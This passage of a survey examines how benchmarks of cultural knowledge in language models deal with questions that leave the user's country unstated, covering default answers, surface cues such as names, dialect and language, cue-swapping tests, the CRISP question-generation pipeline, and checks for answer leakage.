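*Location Not Found* distinguishes a model's capability from its propensity. Capability is whether the model can give the right answer for a particular country, and propensity is which country's answer it gives when the question doesn't specify one. A model may be able to give the retirement age in Peru when asked about Peru, yet give the American one to a user who asks in Spanish without naming a country. Training the model on more facts about Peru would not help that user unless it also changed the model's default country.

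To test capability, the researchers asked the questions again with the locale stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers. Among models with over 70% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and that share was 0.64. The researchers conclude that models don't default to American answers only because they lack knowledge. That is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it, because a strong model might still give the American answer only when it doesn't know the local one. Strong models can also give fewer American answers in total, even if those answers make up a larger share of their mistakes.

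LocQA covers facts such as laws, dates and electric plugs, so it can't show whose customs a model assumes. The closest evidence on customs comes from Arif and colleagues, who found that advice written with no country specified fits five English-speaking countries best.

### One answer, several answers or a question

If no single answer is right, a test writer still has to decide which replies are good. A model could choose the most likely answer, list several, attach a condition ("if the family is Chinese, a clock may be unwelcome") or ask where the user is. In the invented example, a reply that lists both 911 and 999 serves 75% of users. That list is more useful than a question to someone who needs an ambulance, but someone who wants help with a card can easily say where they are.

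Guidance for models tends to base the decision to ask for clarification on how much a wrong assumption would matter. OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. A prompt for factual questions in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses a narrower test, under which the model should ask if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. Under this test, asking is partly a sign of knowledge, because a model that can reliably give only 911 as the emergency number has no reason to ask which country the user means, while one that can also give 999 does.

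One set of instructions in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tells a model not to ask about anything that has "a clear conventional default", and also not to silently assume the most familiar reading. These rules are compatible for most requests, but they conflict for a question about presents or emergency numbers, because the conventional default depends on the culture, and the default a model would choose is probably the most familiar reading.

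In practice, models seldom ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Some were ambiguous about place, such as a question about the start date of a television series that began on different days in the United States and Britain. The models usually answered directly more than 95% of the time, and even the ones that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when the researchers asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. Those figures overstate how well the models detect ambiguity, since many also called a lot of clear questions ambiguous. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may ask more. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers because human raters find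 them helpful.

If a user has already said where she lives in an earlier conversation, a model may not need to ask. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,936 requests, such as one for a reliable mobile carrier, whose answers depend on something the user revealed while discussing another topic. Systems with long histories usually search for earlier conversations that resemble the new request. On the 895 requests that depended on age, location, or religion and culture, a standard search for the five most similar conversations found a relevant one less than 1% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose relevant conversations that looked unlike the request, so this is close to a worst case, but it shows that a wrong default can persist even when the system has the information to correct it.

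Graders have the same problem as models when a question lacks context. *Contextualized Evaluations* took 3,580 queries from five widely used datasets, and three models unanimously classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The researchers invented a context for each query, in the form of follow-up questions with the user's answers, and showed it to the people and models comparing two replies. Agreement among the graders rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some comparisons a different model came out ahead. Without the context, each grader had presumably imagined a different user.

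The same method can replace a single meaningless score with several useful ones. A grader can judge one default reply as if an American had asked, then as if a Briton had, and report both results. When the researchers did something similar, the default replies seemed to suit users from rich Western countries best, although human and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately.

### Rewarding a warning wherever it appears

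A common solution for questions that involve customs is to credit any reply that mentions the relevant custom, as Nunchi-Bench does. If a custom matters in every question, this rubric favours a model that warns about customs in every reply.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has 20 requests in which a custom matters and 80 in which none does. Model A usually distinguishes the two kinds of request. Model B ends every reply with a list of customs that includes the relevant one whenever there is one.

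| | Warnings where a custom matters | Warnings where none does | Score on the first 20 requests | Correct decisions on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80% | 92% |
| Model B | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 20% |

Testing only the first 20 requests puts the wrong model on top. The last column corrects this, but it treats a needless warning as being just as bad as a missed one, which is rarely true. If p is the chance that the custom matters to the people involved, M the cost of missing it and N the cost of a needless warning, then a warning is worth giving when

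p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (M + N).

If spoiling an old man's birthday is 19 times as bad as making the user read an unnecessary sentence, the model should mention the clock taboo whenever the chance that it matters is above 5%. Without any cue, neither the model nor the test writer knows whether the chance is that high. Clocks, scissors, umbrellas and bouquets with an even number of flowers are also each unlucky gifts somewhere, and if a model mentioned every such belief in reply to a simple request for a card, users would soon stop reading its replies.

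*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) asks models to choose between following a local custom and allowing a personal preference that conflicts with it. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest should wait for the host but would rather eat while the food is hot. A small Mistral model followed the custom more than 99% of the time, and did so almost as often even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. GPT-5.4-mini and a small Llama model allowed the preference in roughly a third of cases. Mistral would look like the most culturally competent of the three if the answer key always counted the custom as correct.

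### People who share a label and disagree

These scenarios name the country, so their ambiguity is of a different kind. Borah and colleagues treat neither choice as the right one. To see how people decide, they recruited 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States and used 63 of the scenarios, set in the participants' own countries and elsewhere. For each scenario, participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the scenario's country would consider appropriate.

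Agreement was lowest when the scenario took place in the participant's own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with research showing that people see more variety within their own group and think about unfamiliar groups in simpler terms. If that is right, high agreement among the people who check a test may mean that the norm is clear, or that the checkers know the country mainly by reputation. CulturalBench used local checkers, which avoids the second problem, but kept only the questions on which they agreed, which hides their disagreement.

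Participants' own choices also differed from their judgments about what was appropriate. Brazilians put the personal preference first in 42% of their choices but only 30% of their judgments, while South Africans did so in 34% of their choices and 41% of their judgments. An answer key based on what people call appropriate would therefore differ from one based on what they say they would do. The participants were ordinary residents rather than experts on etiquette, and the two options did not allow for a compromise such as asking the host.

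A test can take disagreement into account by comparing a model's choices with the full spread of human answers. Suppose 70% of people would follow a custom and 30% would not. A model that always follows it gets full marks if the majority answer is counted as correct, but it follows the custom 30 percentage points more often than people do. In the study, Qwen often matched the majority's choice but still did poorly when compared with the full spread of answers. Borah and colleagues also had each model answer in the role of different people, and checked whether its answers varied most on the scenarios that divided the participants. The best correlation was only 0.24.

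AlKhamissi and colleagues, who reviewed 20 benchmarks, object on principle to treating a majority vote as the truth, and they criticise several benchmarks for doing so, including NormAd and the shopping test of Qiu and colleagues. They argue that anthropologists regard disagreement as a basic feature of cultural life, and that a few annotators cannot speak for a whole group across its differences of class, gender, generation and religion. They recommend "plural ground truths", which means recording where people disagree and why, and letting the communities concerned decide which disagreements matter.

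A question with no single right answer is harder to score, but the scoring need not be arbitrary. Some Chinese families would dislike being given a clock and others would not care. A reply saying that some people, especially older relatives, see a clock as a bad omen is accurate for both. A reply saying that Chinese people never give clocks is false, but it would get full marks under a rubric that only requires a mention of the taboo.

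A label can also leave it unclear whose customs apply. "My Korean roommate" doesn't specify whether she and the user live in Seoul or Boston, or how long she has been there. In *Whose Norms?*, models applied the local custom most strictly when both people came from the same country and were more lenient towards a foreigner. That seems sensible, but models get no credit for it if the answer key records only one norm per country.

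### Norms that cross borders

An answer key can also be wrong about how widely a norm applies. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test whether models know whom a norm applies to. Their benchmark has 2,348 norms labelled specific, each belonging to one of 49 countries, and 975 that they consider universal, such as the ban on torture. They call it inflation when a model applies a specific norm too widely, deflation when it treats a universal norm as one culture's custom, and displacement when it assigns a norm to the wrong country.

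The results for 21 models depended heavily on the form of the question. When models had to call each norm universal or specific, deflation was more common than inflation. Deflation reached 70% for GPT-4.1, while no model's inflation rate was above 8%. When models answered yes or no for one country at a time, inflation was higher than deflation in every model and reached 33% for Llama 4 Maverick. A finding that a model "overgeneralises customs" may therefore apply only to the question format used.

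Part of this reversal comes from the scoring. In the yes-or-no format, a specific norm counts as inflated if the model answers yes for any country except the one in the key. For example, the key labels the norm against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as Chinese because the gesture recalls a funeral rite. The gesture has the same association in Japan, so a correct yes for Japan is scored as an error. All 21 models made more of these errors with a country from the same region than with the two countries from other regions. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot tell neighbours apart precisely enough, but some of the errors may be correct answers about customs that neighbours share.

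The same doubt affects the benchmark's harm figures. In another task, models judged whether statements about a culture were accurate, and some statements attributed one country's norm to a neighbouring country. Depending on the model, the judge rated 41% to 71% of the replies to these statements as harmful, mostly because the model had accepted the statement or given other incorrect guidance. But accepting the statement is an error only if the neighbouring country does not share the norm, and the answer key records the norm only for the first country.

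The selection of norms hides some of the ambiguity. Three annotators reviewed each of 4,345 candidates, and the researchers dropped the 23.5% for which fewer than two confirmed the proposed label. Many of the borderline cases concerned hospitality, respect for family or religious rules about food, where a widely shared value takes a local form. Three votes between two labels always produce a majority, so at least two annotators must have rejected the proposed label for each dropped norm, although Liang and colleagues describe these norms as ones on which the annotators could not agree. The annotators were unanimous on 97% of the remaining norms, which makes the answer key look more certain than the boundary between local and universal norms is.

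## When a surface cue does the work of the missing name

A test writer can make a vague question answerable by adding a cue, such as the red envelopes at the birthday party. But a strong cue may let a model answer by keyword matching, the problem that led writers to leave out the culture's name. If a model associates "red envelopes" and "clock" with the taboo against giving clocks as readily as it does "Chinese" and "clock", it can still answer this way, and test writers can't tell from its score whether it did.

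A country is often easy to identify from a text even without its name. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, took statements about the cultures of 22 countries, removed the country names and trained a simple classifier to recover them from the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B. The classifier scored 53.2 out of 100, where guessing would score about 4.5. A perfect score was impossible because some statements (such as that tea is popular) fit many countries, and the list counted England, Scotland and the United Kingdom separately. The result shows that the remaining words contain information about the country, but not that the model would use it in an answer.

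### One word before the question

Veselovsky and colleagues tested the effect of putting a single word, which had no connection with the question, in front of the unlabelled question. They chose the word at random from a dish, a currency, a city and an object for each country. For Turkey, these were "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" and "nazar" (a charm against the evil eye). A model might be given "baklava" and then asked whether the user's name was more likely to be Liam or Alparslan.

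The researchers then recalculated the explicit–implicit gap, replacing the plain unlabelled accuracy with the accuracy with the added word. For Aya Expanse 8B on Bangladesh, the gap fell from 68 points to 28. The table shows each model's average over the five countries, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap without the word | Gap with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 30 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 16 |
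| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 39 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 7 |

Overall, the word closed about half the gap. The gap shrank in 32 of the 35 combinations of model and country, and grew by no more than three points in the other three. A word that gives no information about the user can therefore provide much of the benefit of a label.

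The questions make it unusually easy to answer from a surface cue. One of the two options is usually American, so "baklava" only has to make Alparslan look more likely than Liam. In a few cases the added word may even be the answer, since "Istanbul" is also an option in the questions about cities. Warning about a wall clock would take more steps, because a model would have to connect the cue to a particular taboo. The published gaps combine all question types, so they do not show how much the added word helped with customs.

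It is also unclear how the models interpreted the word. A person who saw "baklava" before a question in Turkish might reasonably take it as a hint. The researchers always matched the word to the country, so the results cannot show how a model would answer the same question with "borscht" in front of it.

### Names

A question writer can avoid "my Korean roommate" by giving the roommate a Korean name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, measured how much a name alone changes an answer. They told models that the user had one of 900 first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and then asked general questions about food, clothing and traditions. A model judge labelled whether the first suggestion in each reply leaned towards the name's culture, and its labels matched human labels on 91% of 300 replies. Replies lean towards some cultures even without a name, so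 the researchers subtracted the rate measured without one.

The effect was strongest for names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States, with increases of about 20 to 35 percentage points. For Canadian, Swedish and Swiss names, some models gave fewer suggestions from the country than with no name. A Swedish name may therefore give the model little information about culture, unlike "my roommate Takashi", which may work almost like a culture label.

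Names that several countries share cause a further problem. With the name Jun, 19.5% of replies leaned towards Japan, 10.1% towards China and 2.8% towards the Philippines. When the models could list several countries for a Canadian name, they often included Canada, but when they had to pick one, they chose a different country for 92.5% of those names. Pawar and colleagues call this the flattening of identities. Choosing another country can also be a sensible guess, because far more people called Mark live in the United States than in Canada. A question that relies on "Mark" to suggest a Canadian has the same fault as the question about the emergency number, because the prompt does not support the answer in its key.

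### Interests, memberships and dialect

Other cues come from what people do or how they write. In *Stereotype or Personalization*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent four models 160,000 invented requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods in the United States. In some requests, the user stated their race and asked the model to keep it in mind. In others, the user wrote with features of a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for the National Urban League, which mainly serves Black communities.

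When users said they were Black, the recommended neighbourhoods had about 18.5% more Black residents on average than when users gave no sign of their race. Mentions of associated organisations and activities moved the recommendations in the same direction, but by less. The researchers chose these cues by asking each model to list ten things it associated with each group and keeping those that appeared on only one group's list. This practically guarantees that each cue works as a keyword for its group. A test writer who asks a model for "typically Korean" details to put in an unlabelled question also risks getting keywords.

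An association can also affect a model without appearing in its direct answers. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated users who asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. One user might say he often ate miso soup and ask what else to try. After six exchanges, a classifier used the model's internal activations to predict the user's race. For Gemma 2 9B, it predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

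However, when the user asked directly about his race, at most 2% of replies named the stereotyped group. The association appeared in replies to other requests. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from his own culture, for example, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

The classifier's predictions don't prove that Gemma had formed a belief about the user, because they may reflect an association with the topic instead. The researchers had trained the classifier on introductions in which people stated their race, and talk of miso soup may produce activations similar to those for the word "Asian" no matter who is eating the soup.

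### The language of the question

A test in Turkish always contains at least one cue, the language itself, but models do not always use it. Veselovsky and colleagues added a sentence that named only the language, such as "I am currently speaking English". Across the five languages, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 60% to 84%, close to the 88% it reached with the country label. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 78% to 89%, the same as with the label. The sentence helped the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B much less, raising its accuracy from 56% to 65%, while the label raised it to 90%.

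A model that can process Turkish can already detect that a question is in Turkish, so the sentence emphasizes the language without adding information. Like the change to Gemma's activations, it seems to have helped the models use a hint they already had.

Language also affects scores in another way, because a model may simply read Turkish less well than English. To separate the two effects, a test needs general questions, such as ones about arithmetic, in both languages. Here is an example with invented scores:

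| Questions | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 70% |
| About Turkish customs | 60% | 55% |

On the raw scores, English looks like the better language for asking about Turkish customs. But using Turkish costs the model 20 points on general questions and only 5 on customs. The advantage of Turkish for reaching local knowledge is therefore

(55 − 60) − (70 − 90) = 15 points.

Subtracting percentages is crude, since a gain from 90% to 95% may be harder to achieve than one from 50% to 55%. Statistical models that place question difficulty and language model ability on one scale account for this better. Comparisons made this way suggest that asking in the local language usually helps language models recall local knowledge, although their weaker comprehension of that language often hides the benefit. This fits TaarofBench, where translating the scenarios into Persian improved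 every model's performance.

### Answer options as cues

In a multiple-choice question, the options can supply what the prompt leaves out. Suppose a model can choose to write a cheerful, funny or formal card to go with the wall clock, or to first ask whether the family could see a clock as a bad omen. Only the last option mentions a custom. A model that has never heard of the taboo could choose it after working out that the test is about culture.

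An option can also look right because it sounds kinder or more careful. Veselovsky and colleagues removed the country from a CulturalBench question that asks which kind of celebration best expresses a collective cultural identity. One option is a potluck where people bring dishes from their own ethnic backgrounds, and the other is to celebrate only the most widely recognised national holiday. The potluck sounds more generous, whatever country the question was about. Options like these may help explain why models scored 70% to 78% in CultureLens's choice format when the prompt gave no country. A simple check is to show a model the options without the question and see whether it still beats chance, which would mean the options contain clues to the answer.

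The mix of options can also let a model answer correctly without cultural knowledge. With one American and one Turkish option, a model that always avoids the American one gets the Turkish question right. The researchers therefore also made a version with an option from each of the five countries, where the same rule would be right only a quarter of the time. With the country label, Gemma 2 9B scored 84% to 91% on this version, so it was doing more than avoiding American answers. Without the label, it scored 22% to 42%, compared with 20% for guessing.

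### When reading a cue is a skill

People also use cues. A guest who notices red envelopes on the table and leaves a wrapped clock in the car, because many Chinese people consider clocks unlucky gifts, has shown good judgment. It is likewise reasonable for a model to use a cue if the cue affects the answer because of what it suggests about the people involved.

Jin, Heil and colleagues, in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, describe a process with two steps. A model infers a user's background from cues, then adapts its response to that background. In a shortcut, the cue changes the answer without the inference:

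- competent use: cue → likely background → answer;
- shortcut: cue → answer.

The user in CAPRI who mentions 25 °C makes such a shortcut possible, from Celsius straight to metres.

A competent reader also gives a cue no more weight than it deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are Japanese, and that 60% of them mention miso soup at some point, compared with 3% of everyone else. The probability that a user who mentions it is Japanese is

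(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.29.

Miso soup is 20 times as common in the Japanese users' conversations as in other users', yet a user who mentions it is still probably not Japanese. A reply that assumes the user is Japanese treats the cue as if it named the user's culture. With this much uncertainty, a conditional remark is much better.

Asking a model whether it relied on a cue is not a good test. Kantharuban and colleagues asked the models whether race had influenced their recommendations and found that the replies obscured its effect. A more reliable method is to change the cue and see whether the answer changes when it should. For the wall clock, this takes four versions of the request:

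| Version | What the user mentions | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Original cue | The guests will bring red envelopes | Mention that a clock may be unwelcome |
| Another cue from the same culture | The family will serve longevity noodles | Mention that a clock may be unwelcome |
| Misleading cue | The family is Norwegian and the card will go in a red envelope | Write the card |
| Person who does not follow the custom | The father is Chinese, collects clocks and asked for this one | Write the card |

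A model that warns about every clock passes the first two versions and fails the other two, and a model that never warns does the opposite. A model that has only linked red envelopes with unlucky clocks fails the second and third. A model could still pass all four by association if it had learned to connect both noodles and red envelopes with China, but it would then be using those associations much as the guest at the party does.

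### What happened when researchers swapped the cues

The largest swap experiment concerns race and gender in the United States rather than customs. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled each group with a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a label such as "User is a Black male". They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

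For each request, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue, then checked whether different cues moved the same answers in the same way. Different lists of Black names had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. On average, the effects of two types of cue for the same racial group had a correlation of 0.66, while the effects of the same type of cue for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98.

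The 0.98 correlation is partly good news, because race should not affect the answers to these questions. The same figure would be worrying in a test of customs, where the culture should affect the answers. All the correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured every change against the same set of answers, and any chance variation in those answers affects the results for all the cues alike. Still, the type of cue clearly had its own effects.

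Those effects were large enough to reverse conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave opposite answers about which racial group received the higher salary figure or more "yes" replies. A conclusion based on a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Weeber and colleagues found closer agreement between cues and also warn that some commonly used cues are rare in real conversations.

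Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to infer each user's race, which helps separate competent use from shortcuts. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.3% of Black users from the label, 9.7% from dialect and fewer than 2% from earlier conversations. OLMo never inferred that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. The wording therefore seems to have affected OLMo's answers directly. There was also evidence that inferences about race affected answers. In seven of the nine combinations, the race a model inferred helped predict its answer, and did so better than the race the researchers had meant to signal.

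These results make the second row of the clock table harder to interpret. If a model warns about the clock when the user mentions red envelopes but not when she mentions longevity noodles, it may have used a shortcut in the first case, or it may fail to link the noodles to the same culture. A tester can check by asking the model separately which culture each cue suggests, as Miao and colleagues did with countries in CAPRI, and then comparing only the cues it identifies correctly.

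Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a similar test with a misleading cue. Their simulated users introduced themselves as members of one group, then talked for six rounds about things stereotypically associated with another group. For example, one user said he was a man and then asked about clothing design. A competent reader should believe him, since an interest in clothes doesn't contradict what he said.

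The models did so only in part. In Llama, the classifier predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. In Gemma, stereotypes outweighed the introduction for several groups. For example, among users who said they were White, the classifier predicted the stereotyped race more often than the stated one. The effect on what the models wrote was smaller. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. All three models were small and date from 2024, so stronger ones may give more weight to what users say about themselves.

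The closest evidence for the last row of the table comes from people whose preferences conflict with a custom. The CCBENCH personas who avoid norms are one example, although a model's default behavior can look like skill with them. *Whose Norms?* provides a cleaner case, in which the small Mistral model's results suggest that it would warn the clock collector too.

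## Writing questions that neither give the answer away nor leave it open

A fair question about the clock needs enough detail for a reader who knows the taboo to see that it applies, but not so much that a reader who doesn't know it could tell something is wrong. These requirements conflict because nearly every detail that helps the first reader also helps the second.

The table takes the request for a birthday card through seven drafts, each of which changes the one before.

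| Draft | Change | What it fixes | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "My colleague's father turns seventy on Saturday and I've bought him a wall clock. Can you write the card?" | (starting point) | For most families, a cheerful card is the right answer |
| 2 | Add "The guests are bringing red envelopes." | Suggests a Chinese family | Vietnamese families use red envelopes too |
| 3 | Add "He grew up in Chengdu." | Settles the culture | The name of a Chinese city is almost a culture label |
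| 4 | Replace Chengdu with "His wife made the restaurant renumber table four." | Shows that the family cares about bad omens | Invites the model to look for bad omens |
| 5 | Replace table four with "They're serving longevity noodles." | Supports the first cue without mentioning bad luck | A model that knows the taboo may still just write the card |
| 6 | Replace the request with "I also have a tea set. Which should I give him?" | Makes the model take a position on the clock | A guess is right half the time |
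| 7 | Add "The clock would look better in their hall." | Gives a model that doesn't know the taboo a reason to pick the clock | Some readers who know the taboo may accept that reason |

Even the word "longevity" in "longevity noodles" gives a little away, because it suggests that symbols matter at this party. "Long noodles" would hint at less, but fewer readers would recognise the custom. The tempting reason in draft 7 also needs care. If the user wrote that the father had admired the clock, the father might be someone who ignores the taboo, and the question would be open again. Draft 5 tests whether a model will interrupt a simple task to give a warning, while draft 7 mostly tests whether it knows the custom.

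A writer already knows the answer, so she can't judge alone whether a question gives away too much or too little. She needs readers from inside and outside the culture. If readers from the culture miss the problem, the question is too vague. If outsiders find it, either the question gives the answer away or ordinary good manners are enough to answer it.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that native speakers outscored non-Iranians by 39.5 percentage points on TaarofBench scenes where taarof was expected, but by only 9.1 points (90.9% against 81.8%) where it was out of place. The latter scenes are therefore a weak test of knowledge of Persian customs by themselves, though they are still useful as controls. Where taarof was expected, politeness was not enough. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7% of those replies did what taarof requires.

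### How CRISP writes and checks its questions

Recruiting two groups of readers for thousands of questions is expensive. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, gave the job to language models instead. They wanted scenes for training a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to give better ones, and they set some aside as a test. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Collecting norms.** The researchers took 1,636 norms from CulturalBench, NormAd and FORK, a test about food, and had 1,629 left after removing duplicates. Where a source had only multiple-choice questions, a DeepSeek model turned each question and its right answer into a one-sentence norm.
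2. **Choosing settings.** For each norm, GPT-5.5 proposes up to three settings, with a time, a place, an occasion, a relationship between the people and a reasonable-looking action that would be a mistake. Each new setting must differ from the earlier ones in at least two such respects, so a new city or name is not enough.
3. **Writing the scene.** A model turns the setting into a short story that ends in a decision, and writes a hidden reference answer.
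4. **Solving.** GPT-5.5, without access to the norm, says what the person should do and why. It also lists the norms it has inferred and the details that support each one.
5. **Verifying.** GPT-5.5, now with the norm and the reference answer, gives five yes-or-no scores. They cover whether the action is appropriate (A), whether details in the scene support the inferred norm (E), whether that norm matches the target (N), whether the reasoning supports the action (R) and whether the scene or question leaks the norm (L).

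Fixed rules then decide what happens next:

| Verifier's scores | Next step |
|---|---|
| L = 1 | Revise the question |
| A = 0 or N = 0 | Revise the question |
| A = N = 1 and L = 0, but E or R is 0 | Give the solver advice and let it try again |
| A = E = N = R = 1 and L = 0 | Keep the question |

When a question needs revision, one model identifies the problem and another rewrites the scene, for example by adding a cue or removing one that points to the wrong custom. The rewriting instructions also require the right action to depend on the norm rather than on logic, convenience or politeness. The procedure drops any question that has not passed after five rounds.

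In total, 4,430 questions about 19 cultures passed. The researchers then cut the test portion from 459 questions to 222 by keeping only questions based on norms from NormAd, which states its norms directly. That left 4,192 questions, including 3,970 for training and tuning.

The questions do not name the concept, but the solver's prompt names the culture. The template that Yuan and colleagues used to collect answers from other models also names it, and asks for reasoning that leads to "the most specific culture-linked convention". The verifier does not accept the country's name alone as evidence for a norm, so each scene should contain other cues. But because the solver always has the name, its success cannot show that those cues would be enough without it, and anyone who removed the name would have to run the whole check again.

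One result suggests that good answers depend on the norm. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate three small models' answers from 1 to 5, and separately rate whether the written reasoning had identified the norm. Answers averaged 2.3 when the reasoning missed the norm, 3.7 when it partly identified the norm and 4.8 when it clearly did. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both ratings and was shown the norm each time, so shared errors may exaggerate the pattern.

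### What the solver lets through

CRISP treats every failure to find the norm as a fault in the question. If GPT-5.5 had never learned about the clock taboo, it would recommend the clock, the verifier would mark the action as wrong, and the scene would go back for revision. Revision would add cues until GPT-5.5 succeeded or the five rounds ran out. The finished collection therefore contains no scene that GPT-5.5 failed in its final form, and scenes about the norms that models know least are the most likely to have been given extra cues or dropped.

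At least 90% of the candidate scenes passed, since there were at most 4,887 of them (up to three settings for each of 1,629 norms). Some may have passed by luck. If GPT-5.5 had a 30% chance of solving each version of a scene, it would solve at least one of five versions 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

The selection can also hide differences between cultures. If GPT-5.5 knew American customs better than Thai ones, more Thai scenes would need extra cues, and the finished questions would make the model look about equally good at both.

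It is less clear whether this kind of test also favours the model that built it over its rivals. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that it does in machine translation. Each model came first on the test it had both written and graded, and the bias was smaller when it did only one of the two. *Silencer* (2025) found a similar bias in mathematics and language tasks, although some models did worse than expected on tests written by models. In computer security, *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) found no systematic advantage for the models that had built the test. A second set of 40 coding tasks, built by different models, ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, with a correlation above 0.9. Code may be less prone to this bias because a program either passes its tests or does not, whereas a model's idea of a good answer about etiquette can affect both the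 question and the grade.

The evidence from cultural tests is also mixed. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions for *CultureForest* but scored 40% at the Medium level, compared with 53% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model of about the same age. Liu and colleagues, who studied repeated interactions, warn that Google's Gemma models may have benefited because Google's Gemini wrote the scenarios. A Gemma model got the best results, but it may simply have been the strongest of the small models tested.

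None of these studies examined a filter that keeps only the scenes one model can solve. A better rule would be to keep a scene if people from the culture can solve it, whether or not models can. If that is too expensive, test makers can filter with models from several companies, record how many revisions each scene needed, and report scores on the unrevised scenes separately.

### Checking for leaks in a conversation

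When the test is a conversation, the answer can also leak after the writer has finished. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the learner's conversation partner is a larger Gemma model that has access to the norm and strict instructions not to reveal it. To check whether it followed them, the researchers gave GPT-6 Luna the transcripts and the norms and told it to look for two kinds of leak. In the first, the partner states the rule or the behaviour it expects. In the second, the partner's stage directions carry out the behaviour for the learner, for example by describing the learner finishing a plate of fruit when the learner wrote no such thing. For each norm, the checker must report whether a leak occurred and cite the turn and the words.

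The checker found leaks in five of 60 successful conversations (8.3%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 18%. The researchers used the checker only to estimate how common leaks were and did not screen every conversation with it.

This checker covers only what the partner writes, while CRISP's leakage score covers only the scene and the question. A conversational test needs both checks, because the learner is also given the setting, the partner's name and the partner's relationship to the learner. Those details can give the answer away or leave it open. For example, one scenario takes place outside Hastings, a city in New Zealand with a namesake in England. Neither team reports how often people agreed with its leakage check.

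The same study also suggests a way to test for leaks without a judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote 15 norms into ones that no culture teaches, such as showing respect to children instead of seniors, and removed all signs of the partner's culture. No model can have learned such a norm beforehand, so if a model follows one straight away, either the scene or the partner revealed it or the model was lucky. Without notes from earlier attempts, the best small model averaged -0.42 on a scale from -1 to 1, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary scenarios, which suggests that the scenes reveal little by themselves. The comparison is rough because some of the invented norms require rudeness, which models avoid anyway.

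### Machine checks and people from the culture

Human reviewers can reject many questions that pass automatic filters. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from pairs of images. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Only the plate with four is a problem, because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. After automatic filtering, 8,456 pairs remained. Reviewers from the 16 countries concerned then labelled each image and were free to disagree with the intended answer. Only 3,272 pairs, about 39%, survived. Some failed because the image did not match its description, which can't happen with a written scene, so a larger share of text questions would probably survive.

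Liu and colleagues had people from each culture review 100 of their scenarios. The reviewers considered 96% plausible, meaning that such people and settings could exist, and 90% free of noticeable stereotypes. Most of the complaints were about Japanese women's roles. These are good results, but the reviewers did not say whether they could have worked out the norm from the scene.

Seeing the intended answer first can also affect reviewers' judgments. In Liang and colleagues' benchmark, annotators who confirmed or rejected proposed labels were unanimous on nearly all the norms that were kept. When two annotators labelled 100 of the norms from scratch, their kappa was 0.78, which on an evenly balanced sample means about 89% agreement. Part of the difference may come from dropping disputed norms, but people also tend to accept an answer they have already been shown. For the clock question, reviewers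 should therefore choose a present before they see the key, and only then say whether a real family would mind.

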